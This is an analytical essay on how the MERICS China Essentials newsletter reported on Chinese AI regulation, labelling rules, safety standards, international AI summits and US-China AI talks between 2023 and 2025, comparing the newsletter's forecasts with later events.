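# MERICS China Essentials on Chinese AI governance, 2023 to 2025

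## The newsletter and how it reports on China

*China Essentials* is a briefing on current events in China. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, publishes it in English and German. Most of each issue concerns the economy, foreign policy and domestic politics, but between 2023 and 2025 it also covered China's first AI chatbots, the rules on what they may produce, the international summits on AI safety, and the competition with the United States over chips and models. MERICS usually wrote these items within days of the events, for busy readers who make decisions about China. The items therefore record what a well-informed European institute expected at the time, and many of those expectations can now be compared with what happened.

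### The institute

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, founded MERICS on 15 November 2013. According to *Getting China right* (2023), MERICS's press release for its tenth anniversary, the institute then had more than 40 employees from some 15 countries and had kept an office in Brussels since 2019. The foundation, which is the institute's sole shareholder, had provided 33 million euros over the decade and promised another 12 million for the next five years.

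MERICS reported a 2024 budget of just under 4 million euros, 52.6 percent of it from the foundation. MERICS's *Transparency* page lists several German ministries, the German Chancellery, the European Commission and two British government departments among the other funders, and names France and Japan as strategic partners that support the research. In 2024 the German government also decided to add 500,000 euros annually. Companies and public bodies that pay for privileged access as members contributed about 240,000 euros, or roughly 6 percent of the budget.

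MERICS says on its *Governance* page that it "retains sole editorial control over its ideas and products", refuses money from anyone who seeks to control its findings, and gives clients and members no influence over research results. Outsiders can't audit these promises, but the published list of funders shows them where to look for possible influence. One funder in 2024 was the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. *China Essentials* covered the summit before that funding year, though, and was fairly unenthusiastic about what the British had achieved.

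MERICS has poor relations with Beijing. On 22 March 2021, the EU sanctioned Chinese officials and one entity over alleged human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and China imposed its own sanctions the same day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant EU Entities and Personnel* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed ten individuals and four entities, including MERICS, and accused them all of maliciously spreading "lies and disinformation". MERICS (2021) regretted the decision and rejected the allegations.

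The practical effect of the sanctions on MERICS is not entirely clear. The ministry barred "the individuals concerned and their families" from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted them and associated companies and institutions from doing business with China. None of the ten individuals worked for MERICS, and the ministry did not say how listing an institute affects its staff. Two and a half years later, MERICS wrote that its researchers were contending with "limited access", but described this as a problem for China researchers around the world, as Beijing tries to control the flow of information. The sanctions are therefore probably only part of the reason for the limited access.

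The sources listed under the AI items are government documents, news reports and published commentary, with no interviews from inside China. This is consistent with work done from a distance, but it is only weak evidence of it, since a short news briefing would probably rely on published material anyway. An outsider can therefore check most of the factual claims against the same documents.

### What an issue contains

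*China Essentials* appears every two weeks on average, according to MERICS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The numbering suggests a slightly slower pace of one issue every two and a half to three weeks, since issue 16 came out on 9 November in 2023, 10 October in 2024 and 13 November in 2025. MERICS still covered Baidu's chatbot announcement, the Bletchley summit and the DeepSeek shock each within about ten days.

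Members receive the briefing by email, but anyone can sign up for free. At the end of 2024 MERICS had 56 members, 32 from the public sector and 24 from the private sector. The institute also advises the German parliament and government, and its analysts brief ministries, industry associations, companies and NGOs. The writing reflects this readership. Items often end with what a development means for Europe or for "democratic governments", and they explain Chinese politics to people who do not follow it daily.

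A regular issue has four parts. Issue 16 of MERICS's *China Essentials* (2023), seven pages long as a PDF, is typical:

- The **top story** is the longest item, in continuous prose. In this issue it dealt with real-estate and local-government debt.
- **Metrix** takes a single number and explains it, here the one trillion yuan of new treasury bonds that China's legislature had authorised.
- The **topics** are shorter items, three in this case: military communications with the US, the British AI summit, and public mourning for the former premier Li Keqiang.
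- The **MERICS China Digest** summarises other outlets' reports in a sentence or two each, with the outlet and the date.

Under each top story and topic stands a list headed "Media coverage and sources". The German edition follows the same order.

Items carry no byline, so readers can attribute a judgement only to the analyst whom MERICS quotes at the end, under the label "MERICS analysis". This is a little at odds with the institute's principles, under which the views in its publications are solely those of their authors. It seems safest to treat the analysis as the named analyst's view, published under the institute's name, and the rest of the item as the joint work of the editorial team and the analysts.

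The special issue of MERICS's *China Essentials* of 27 November 2025, "China in 2026", replaced the usual division into top story and topics with four forecasts arranged by field. Each forecast ended with a quotation from an analyst.

MERICS has several other products that are easy to confuse with *China Essentials*. *China Industries*, a monthly brief on industrial policy, stays much closer to the policy documents than *China Essentials* does. Its issue of 6 December 2023 reports five developments from a stated period of about five weeks. The item on humanoid robots gives the policy's Chinese title, the ministry that issued it and the date of issue. *China Essentials* has no fixed entry for these details, and its links may or may not include the legal text. *Europe China 360°*, also monthly, covers relations between Europe and China.

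MERICS also publishes signed comments, podcasts and long reports. *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025) examines the whole chain from chips to language models. It belongs to the China Tech Observatory, a separate three-year project with funding from the German research ministry. Arguments in such reports should not be attributed to *China Essentials*, even when the same analyst worked on both.

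### ChatGPT and Ernie Bot, February 2023

The first of the AI items appeared in issue 3 of 2023, in mid-February. The American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three months earlier, and the Chinese search company Baidu had announced its own chatbot on 7 February. The item, a topic of three short paragraphs, is a good example of the standard form.

MERICS's *China Essentials* reported under "The facts" that ChatGPT could answer questions in paragraphs, summarise documents and pass an MBA exam, and that Baidu would release a similar bot in March.

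The "What to watch" section sets out what MERICS expects to happen. For example, MERICS considered Baidu the Chinese company most likely to keep pace with the US, because it held a large amount of Chinese internet data for training and had worked on AI for years. Baidu also had ERNIE, a large language model, which learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next words and can be used to build a chatbot. Since much of the world's research on language processing was open, MERICS concluded that Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, "may not be far behind" its Western competitors.

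The "MERICS analysis" then covers the misuse of language models and does not discuss Baidu's prospects. MERICS wrote that models trained on internet text can reproduce biases and hate speech. It called it "an open question" how far the Chinese state would tolerate chatbot output, even from a model trained on a heavily censored internet. It also wrote that language models combined with image and voice generation could produce mass propaganda, which it called an imminent issue for democratic governments. No analyst is named for these judgements or for the item on the Chinese spy balloon in the same issue, while the other three main items all quote someone by name.

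The newsletter's March date for Ernie Bot was correct. According to a photo caption in *Industrial Policy and Technology*, MERICS's dated list of its publications in this field, Baidu's chief executive Robin Li introduced the chatbot at an event in Beijing on 16 March 2023. Baidu opened it to the general public in China on 31 August, after regulatory approval. MERICS was inaccurate in writing that Baidu had "recently unveiled" ERNIE, since the company's researchers had published the first model of that name in 2019.

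The forecast about quality is harder to score, because "may not be far behind" gives no benchmark or time span and almost any result short of outright failure would fit it. The reasoning behind it was only partly right, since open research did help Chinese developers catch up, but Baidu's store of data did not make it the obvious front-runner. In January 2025, MERICS's *DeepSeek + US China policy under Trump + Real estate* led with a Chinese model that rivalled the best American ones. Its developer was DeepSeek, a privately backed start-up, and the story did not mention Baidu.

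The question about tolerance was the most important in the item, and calling it open was reasonable in February 2023. But MERICS mentioned no Chinese regulation, and the three sources it listed were a Reuters report on Baidu, a Chinese business newspaper and a magazine article on the origins of ChatGPT. A reader could easily have concluded that Beijing had not yet formed a view. Within eleven weeks, by 2 May, the institute had given a fairly definite answer in a different publication, a signed comment by its analysts Rebecca Arcesati and Wendy Chang titled "China outpaces Europe in regulating generative AI – on CCP terms". Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request, and CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.

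Beijing's tolerance for chatbot output may also change over time. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that the competing aims of control and growth have shaped Chinese AI policy since the top leadership began to pay close attention in 2017. They say the balance between the two shifts in cycles, depending on how strong China believes its technology and economy are. If they are right, observers have to keep tracking that tolerance, and a briefing published every few weeks is quite well suited to doing so.

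### The AI items from 2023 to 2025

| Date | Issue | Subject | Place in the issue | Analyst quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2023 | 3/2023 | ChatGPT and Baidu's Ernie Bot | Topic | None |
| 9 November 2023 | 16/2023 | British summit on AI risks | Topic | Rebecca Arcesati |
| 29 August 2024 | Not in MERICS's list | US-China competition over AI | First in the issue's title | Not in MERICS's list |
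| 10 October 2024 | 16/2024 | Labelling of AI-generated content | Third in the issue's title | Not in MERICS's list |
| Late January 2025 | 2/2025 | DeepSeek | Top story | Rebecca Arcesati |
| 27 November 2025 | 17/2025 | AI as a driver of the economy | Science and technology part of a special issue | Wendy Chang |

The table covers only issues that readers can open online, plus two from 2024 listed by title in MERICS's dated list. It is a minimum, since other issues may well contain AI items that are not mentioned in their titles. The web title of the DeepSeek issue begins with the top story, so the August 2024 item was probably a top story too.

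Even in these issues, AI was one subject among many. The issue with the ChatGPT item also covered the diplomat Wang Yi's trip to Europe, a speech by Xi Jinping, the spy balloon and a stock-market listing in New York. The DeepSeek story ran alongside items on a property developer's losses and complaints about cheap generic drugs. The newsletter covered AI when it made news rather than monitoring Chinese AI governance continuously, and MERICS did much of its closer work on the subject in comments and reports.

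Two Chinese government bodies recur in the coverage. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on rules for generative AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) is responsible for research policy, and its vice minister Wu Zhaohui led the Chinese delegation to Bletchley Park. MOST talked to foreigners about AI safety but lacked the relevant powers at home. MERICS noted in November 2023 that the ministry does not handle the auditing of algorithms or the testing and certification of models.

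The other recurring term is export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a short introduction on the institute's website, describes their aim as "hobbling" Chinese progress, mainly because of concern about military uses. Chips matter because developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model, a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. By January 2025 the US government had also announced limits on exporting certain unpublished model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. When a company publishes its weights, as DeepSeek did, anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt the model.

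## Chinese rules for generative AI and labelled content

In February 2023, *China Essentials* left open how far the Chinese state would tolerate chatbots' output. The CAC began to answer that question less than two months later. On 11 April it published draft measures for generative AI, open for public comment until 10 May, according to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* The binding Interim Measures followed in July and took effect on 15 August 2023.

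The CAC already had rules to build on. In 2019 the Chinese app ZAO, which let users put their own faces into film clips, became very popular within days, and the regulator responded by ordering online services to label AI-generated content. Broader rules on "deep synthesis", an earlier Chinese term for much the same technology, took effect in January 2023.

### From the draft to the Interim Measures

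Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the April draft of the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* into English. The draft placed most duties on "providers", the organisations or individuals that offer chat, text, image or audio generation, whether directly or through an interface that other companies build on. It treated a provider as the producer of everything its model generated, so a company would be responsible for illegal text even if a user had coaxed its chatbot into writing it.

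Before launch, a provider had to submit a security assessment to the CAC and register its algorithm. It also had to vouch for the training data, including that it was accurate and did not infringe intellectual property. The output had to reflect "Socialist Core Values", and banned content included subversion of state power and false information. Once the service was running, the provider had to verify users' identities, protect what they typed, label images and videos, and cut off users who broke the law. If the model produced banned content, the provider had to filter it and retrain the model within three months so that it would not produce the same content again.

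Language models produce plausible text that is sometimes wrong, so no developer in 2023 could promise that all output would be "true and accurate". Developers also could not check billions of web pages for copyright. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) kept the basic design but replaced several guarantees with duties to make an effort.

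| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China; research and internal use exempt |
| Security assessment | Every service, before launch | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy of output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability |
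| Training data | Providers ensure accuracy and diversity | Providers take effective steps to improve them |
| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months | Stop it, remove it, retrain and report it; no fixed period for retraining |
| Users' real identities | Providers must ask for them | No separate clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No separate amount; existing laws apply |

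The change in scope may be smaller than the table suggests. The Chinese sentence in the draft can also be read as covering research and development only when it leads to a public service. On that reading, with the July text the CAC removed a doubt that was worrying laboratories and companies, rather than giving up a power it had firmly claimed.

Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, attribute the substantial revisions to public feedback. The CAC had published the draft alone, but seven bodies issued the final text. The added bodies included MOST and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. Both have reasons to want a strong AI industry and may have pushed for the softer wording, although the timing alone isn't proof.

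The measures kept the main political controls, including the list of banned content and providers' responsibility for output as its producers. The narrower rule on security assessments made little difference to the big chatbots, since a popular chatbot can hardly avoid influencing public opinion. The state was willing to tolerate chatbots if it could examine them first and hold a company responsible afterwards. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the measures took effect, and by the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

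### What readers of China Essentials learned in 2023

Readers of the newsletter learned very little about the draft rules. The issue of 27 April 2023, MERICS's *Shanghai auto show + Chinese ambassador on Ukraine* (2023), covered them only in its digest, with a three-sentence summary of a CNBC story. The summary mentioned socialist values and the ban on subverting state power, but left out the security assessment, the duties on training data and the provider's liability, which mattered most to companies.

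In another piece in the same issue, MERICS argued that Beijing's regulatory crackdown on technology companies had ended and that strategic industries, including AI, could expect more support. Together, the two pieces describe a government that was promoting AI companies and putting new burdens on them in the same month, although MERICS did not connect the pieces.

The issue of 25 May had another digest entry, on an announcement by Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, that it would ask publishers to label AI-generated content. The same issue had a full topic on the CAC's ban on memory chips from the American company Micron. The issues of 22 June and 14 September contain nothing on generative AI rules, although the Interim Measures took effect in August. No full item on the draft or the Interim Measures has turned up from April to August 2023, but another summer issue may contain a short notice.

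MERICS examined the rules more closely in Arcesati and Chang's signed comment of 2 May. The Diplomat's *China Is Blazing a Trail in Regulating Generative AI* (2023) appears to be another version of the same text. The Diplomat version traces the rules back to the ZAO affair and presents the April draft as an effort to keep censorship working. It also suggests that lawmakers in democracies could learn from the duties on labelling, personal data and discrimination, but questions whether China could enforce them all.

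The article correctly predicted that Beijing might have to tolerate some risk of politically sensitive answers. In the softer July wording, which refers to "effective steps", Beijing accepted that no provider can rule them out.

### The labelling item of October 2024

The subject first got its own item on 10 October 2024, in MERICS's *EU-China EV row + China's stock market rally wilts*. In the headline, MERICS asked whether China was a policy model for the West and stated that the country "mandates" clear labelling of AI-generated content, but the first sentence of the text correctly describes new measures that the CAC "has proposed". The CAC had published a draft on 14 September and was still taking comments when the issue came out. One could defend the headline because older rules, which the item mentions, already required labels, but a hurried reader would have thought that the new rules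 were law.

The draft distinguished explicit labels, which are words, sounds or symbols that people notice, from implicit labels, which sit in a file's metadata, where software can read them. MERICS reported that the labelling requirement covered text, images, audio and video, and that labels had to link the content to "the identity of the creator". That phrase is misleading, because the metadata had to include the name or code of the company providing the AI service and a reference number for the content, but did not have to name the person who typed the prompt.

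MERICS rightly singled out the duty on platforms that host other people's content. Under the draft, a video site had to check the metadata of uploaded files and choose between three notices:

- If the metadata contained an implicit label, the site told viewers that the content was AI-generated.
- If there was no such label but the uploader declared the content to be AI-generated, the notice said that it might be.
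- If there was neither, but the site detected a visible label or other traces of AI, it marked the content as suspected.

The older rules mainly applied to the companies that generate content. The draft made a second group of companies responsible for catching what those companies missed, and turned something like Douyin's 2023 house rule into a general duty.

Wendy Chang attributes China's quick pace to the party's tight grip on the internet and to the use of small, separate rules, which she says let regulators keep up with the technology better than one overarching law would. She concludes that the labelling rules "may prove a useful experiment" for other countries. Her judgement is fairly balanced. She neither dismisses Chinese AI regulations as meaningless nor uses them as a political prop, two tendencies that the Carnegie Endowment (2023) had complained of among foreign commentators.

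### The final rules and the "blueprint"

The CAC and three other bodies issued the final labelling measures in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. The measures kept the draft's two kinds of label and three notices, so the newsletter's account of the duties remained largely accurate. A mandatory technical standard, in force from the same day, sets detailed requirements. For example, the height of a label's text on an image must be at least 5 percent of the length of the image's shortest side, and a label at the start of a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds.

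It is harder to tell whether the measures work. Metadata often disappears when someone takes a screenshot or converts a file, and the platform then has to rely on the uploader's honesty or its own detection software. The measures forbid people to remove or forge labels, but don't require platforms to publish how much AI content they catch or miss. Without such figures, other countries can copy the design but can't learn much from how it has worked in China.

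MERICS went further than Chang in the item's opening sentence, writing that China's stepwise regulation "could even be a blueprint for Europe and the US". For labelling, this suggestion came late, because the EU's AI Act had been in force since August 2024. Its Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission had proposed a disclosure rule for deepfakes as early as April 2021. The EU also had a looser version of the duty on platforms, since the Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the steps that very large platforms may have to take against risks.

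California's governor signed the state's AI Transparency Act on 19 September 2024, three weeks before the item appeared. The act requires large providers to put hidden provenance data into images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool for detecting their own systems' output. MERICS mentioned neither this law nor Article 50. Its claim that the US had "sought broad, overarching rules" was also wrong, because Congress had passed no general AI law and the states were largely legislating subject by subject.

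A later development in California supports the newsletter's view. In October 2025 the state added a duty for large online platforms to detect provenance data in content and show it to users from 2027. This resembles the duty China had already placed on platforms, but it doesn't show that California copied China, since lawmakers who found the same gap in a labelling system could independently choose the same fix.

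### Where the speed comes from

The item attributes China's speed partly to the narrowness of the rules. Its "What to watch" paragraph adds that the US and Europe are slower because they try to involve a wider range of public and private interests. The Diplomat made this second point more bluntly in 2023, writing that Beijing could impose broad restrictions "unchallenged".

The dates suggest that a narrow scope speeds up AI rulemaking more than one might expect. The EU needed more than three years to turn a proposal into its broad AI Act. California passed its narrow law in about eight months, even though companies were free to lobby throughout. China took about six months to go from the draft to the final labelling measures, and ten for the deep synthesis rules. The Interim Measures cover far more ground than labels do, yet they took only three months, which The China Project's *China sets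 restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called unusually quick.

China has also been slow to pass a broad AI law. Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023), a law firm's briefing, noted that the government had put a draft AI law on its legislative plan for 2023, but none followed. CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope* observes that Beijing has so far avoided a broad regulation like the European one, and China still appears to have no single AI law in late 2026. In October 2025 the legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The delay suggests that a lack of organised opposition is not enough to produce fast legislation. However, the leadership may not want a broad law yet, because it could burden an industry that they are trying to promote.

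Outside interests have a weaker position in China, and this is clearer once a text is final. Chinese companies had less than six months to prepare for the labelling measures. California finished its text first, but it gave companies more than fifteen months to prepare and then postponed the start date to August 2026, so the Chinese rules took effect eleven months earlier. Chinese regulators do listen to companies, as the 2023 revisions show, but companies have no realistic way to challenge the list of banned political content in court. A democracy that borrowed the narrow format could therefore gain some of China's speed, but probably not all of it.

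The piecemeal method has a drawback that the item does not mention. By September 2025, labelling duties were spread across the 2019 rules, the deep synthesis rules, the Interim Measures and the labelling measures, and Chinese companies had to work out how they fit together. More rules with a narrow scope have followed, including one on facial recognition in 2025. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. The draft would require providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to bring in a human when someone threatens suicide.

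### Standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework

The Interim Measures ban certain content but do not state how reliably a chatbot must avoid it. TC260, a technical committee for cybersecurity standards, set a standard for this in February 2024. Under its requirements, providers must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and commercial violations. At least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable.

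Providers need two more sets of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The second contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. A company therefore can't satisfy the regulator with a chatbot that refuses every question about politics. The committee's requirements became the basis of a national standard in 2025. The requirements are the most precise published answer to the newsletter's question about tolerance.

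The same committee released the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, linking it to China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The voluntary framework separates risks within the technology, such as poor training data or models that nobody can explain, from risks in its use, such as fraud or help with weapons, and matches them with countermeasures. A revised version from September 2025 places more emphasis on open-source models and the possibility that people lose control of advanced systems.

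The labelling item mentions neither the TC260 requirements nor the framework, which was a month old at the time. Its two listed sources are the CAC draft and a *South China Morning Post* article. Leaving the other documents out is defensible in a short item on labels, but it gave readers the impression that Chinese AI regulation was mostly about information control. The framework covered weapons and loss of control, which were closer to what governments had been discussing at the international AI summits.

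## China at AI summits and its safety institutions

The first of these summits took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The British government focused the agenda on the risks of frontier models, and its decision to invite China caused some controversy. A week later, *China Essentials* covered the summit in three paragraphs under the headline "UK summit plants seeds for China and the US to discuss AI risks".

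### The Bletchley item

MERICS's *Central Financial Work Conference + US-China military communications + AI summit* opens its item on the summit by reporting that China and the US had signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries, though one of the 27 was the European Union. The signatories promised to work together to study the risks of frontier models and ways to reduce them. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but MERICS wrote only of "potential dangers for society".

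The "What to watch" paragraph covers the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's position published a few weeks earlier. MERICS described it as the CAC's attempt to present China as a constructive actor while the US was tightening its restrictions on AI chips. It gave two reasons to doubt that concrete cooperation would follow: Chinese government bodies were beginning to compete over AI diplomacy, and MOST had no role in auditing or testing models.

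In the MERICS analysis, Rebecca Arcesati says that countries share an interest in containing the safety risks of powerful language models. In her view, the British settled on minimal common ground so that countries with very different interests and values could take part. She adds that other governments have an interest in understanding what China is doing, since it is putting ambitious AI rules into force while its companies race to release large models. But she advises observers to lower their expectations of cooperation between China and the US on AI safety, because the two are competing strategically over leading technologies.

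The headline is clearly more hopeful than the analysis.

### What a specialist newsletter added

*AI Safety in China #4*, from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covers the same weeks. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, attended the summit, so the account comes from a participant who wanted such meetings to succeed. It is far longer than the MERICS item and is written for readers who already care about the subject.

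MERICS named only the CAC as the source of the Global AI Governance Initiative, but according to Concordia AI, Xi Jinping announced it himself on 18 October at a large forum for China's Belt and Road partners. This slightly weakens the argument about rivalry, because the initiative was the top leadership's policy and MOST's vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, referred to it in his speech at Bletchley.

Unlike MERICS, Concordia AI also summarised the initiative's content. China asked countries to cooperate to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI. It supported testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and wanted developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also insisted on national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI, and supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern the technology. MERICS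 may well have been right about the motive, but its readers could not judge the proposals from its account.

Concordia AI's issue also covered two other developments relevant to MERICS's doubts. Chinese and Western scientists had met in England and called on governments to register models above a certain capability level and to require outside audits. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, was one of the conveners. MOST and nine other departments had also completed rules on ethics reviews. From December 2023, institutions doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields had to set up review committees, and outside experts had to examine certain highly autonomous systems before development. MOST was therefore more involved in AI safety than the item suggests, although an ethics review does not replace testing a finished model.

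Concordia AI took China's attendance and signature as a sign of "appetite in China to engage globally on AI issues". It did not discuss the main reasons for caution, which were chip restrictions and competition between ministries.

Neither newsletter mentioned that Britain and the US had announced the first AI safety institutes at the summit. These government bodies test frontier models and study their risks. In hindsight the omission was serious, because some of China's leading AI experts soon wanted an institute of their own.

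### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports.

In June 2024 several Chinese speakers at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research centre, welcomed the idea of a Chinese safety institute. A month later the Communist Party's leaders adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks. Several groups then seem to have competed to become the national institute. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and the operators of some websites already claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute.

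In the end China chose a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to pick a winner. The members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Tsinghua is the centre of the network and provides its address and telephone number. Besides Yao, the leading figures are:

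- Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet;
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks;
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, who does not appear on the association's website but has been its most prominent advocate.

Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish which part of the government gave it.

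CnAISDA appears to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with 50 million pounds a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA does not test models itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing Academy and one of the MIIT bodies. Their tests range from checks for politically unwelcome answers to checks on whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Outsiders often can't tell how good these tests are.

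MERICS's doubts were mostly justified. Rivalry probably contributed to the fifteen months between Bletchley and the network's launch, although the known contenders were research institutions rather than the ministries MERICS had in mind. The point about MOST was also sound, since the network's testing expertise is outside that ministry. A foreign safety institute now has a Chinese counterpart to contact, but it would still have to work with individual members of the network to run joint tests.

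### Paris, February 2025

CnAISDA debuted at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. A document shared there proposed that the United Nations be the central forum and that the safety institutes exchange methods and findings. It also called for early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a much more senior figure than Wu, to the summit itself as Xi's special representative. But the delegation kept a low profile, according to an attendee's account in Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

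At the 2025 Paris AI summit, China was among more than 60 countries that signed the closing declaration, which Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025) describes as non-binding. The US and Britain did not sign. China's signature meant less for safety than its signature at Bletchley, because the French hosts had moved the focus from safety to AI adoption, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains.

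Shortly before the summit, Arcesati said on the MERICS podcast episode *DeepSeek and the upcoming AI Action Summit, with Rebecca Arcesati* that France had an opportunity to show a European "middle way" between the corporate-driven American approach and the state-driven Chinese one. The summit's declaration was hardly such a middle way, since it was general enough for China to sign without changing anything at home.

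Chinese companies made somewhat more specific promises. At the second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, developers committed to setting risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. The Chinese company Zhipu signed at the time, and two others, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed a domestic version of the commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance.

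### The World AI Conference in Shanghai

China has its own forum for AI diplomacy, the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang opened the July 2024 conference (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony*, 2024). The accompanying *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) called in general terms for promoting AI while keeping it safe, controllable and fair. Yao was much blunter at the same conference, warning that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

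Li proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the conference on 26 July 2025, as reported in China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The same day, the conference published a thirteen-point plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Most of the points concern development: infrastructure, data, energy, open-source software and help for poorer countries. The tenth, on safety, calls for risk assessments, a testing system, shared information about threats and preparations for emergencies.

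The plan sets no deadlines and assigns no tasks to Chinese bodies. It does not mention Li's proposed organisation, and it calls the United Nations the "main channel" for digital governance. The twelfth point, on helping developing countries, suggests platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments, so that countries would accept the results of one another's tests. This would require testing bodies that those countries trust, and CnAISDA is not yet one.

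Singer and colleagues had written in June that the conference would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, judged by how seriously the leaders took frontier risks and whether they made concrete commitments. The action plan is a weak result by that standard. It includes the term "controllability" but neither the 2023 initiative's explicit demand for human control nor CnAISDA's language about catastrophic risks.

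The plan also fits MERICS's reading of the 2023 initiative as an effort to look constructive. But there is some evidence of more serious concern. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's second-highest decision-making body after its Standing Committee, held a study session on AI and called for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

### Talks between the US and China

Chinese and US officials discussed AI risks after Bletchley, as the headline had suggested, at a meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, traces the meeting to the summit between Xi and Joe Biden near San Francisco in November 2023. The Bletchley issue of *China Essentials* mentioned the upcoming summit only in its topic on military communications.

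The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) listed six bodies in the Chinese delegation, including MOST, the CAC, MIIT and the party's foreign affairs office. A foreign ministry official co-chaired the talks. Rivalry among these bodies had evidently not stopped Beijing from forming a joint delegation, although its size might also mean that none of them was willing to stay away.

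According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese account showed very limited consensus and no material outcome. This result supports Arcesati's advice to lower expectations, but it provides little evidence about the Chinese bureaucracy because both governments had set low expectations beforehand. The RSIS commentary suggested human control over nuclear weapons as a subject for later talks. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should decide whether to use such weapons, so some cooperation was possible on a narrow and extremely dangerous subject.

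The dialogue then stopped until Donald Trump visited China in May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the two presidents agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. Arcesati's scepticism was therefore justified for about two and a half years, but the strategic competition she cited did not stop the two governments from agreeing to new talks.

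### What China Essentials reported after Bletchley

*China Essentials* paid little attention to AI diplomacy in the issues that followed these events.

| Event | Issues checked | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| US-China talks in Geneva, 14 May 2024 | 16 and 30 May 2024 | None |
| Seoul summit, 21 and 22 May 2024 | 30 May 2024 | None |
| World AI Conference, July 2024 | 11 July 2024 | None |
| Paris summit and launch of CnAISDA, February 2025 | 13 February and late February 2025 | One digest entry on the summit, nothing on CnAISDA |
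| World AI Conference, late July 2025 | None after the event | No item found |

The most surprising omission is the Geneva talks, because the November 2023 headline had pointed to such talks. Two days after they took place, MERICS ran a topic on American restrictions against Chinese quantum companies and a digest entry on Alibaba's AI investments. At the end of the month, it quoted Arcesati on scientific espionage.

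In July 2024, MERICS China Essentials devoted its top story and all three topics to the upcoming party plenum, and the next issue did not appear until 29 August. Another MERICS publication covered that summer's Shanghai conference but focused on its robots.

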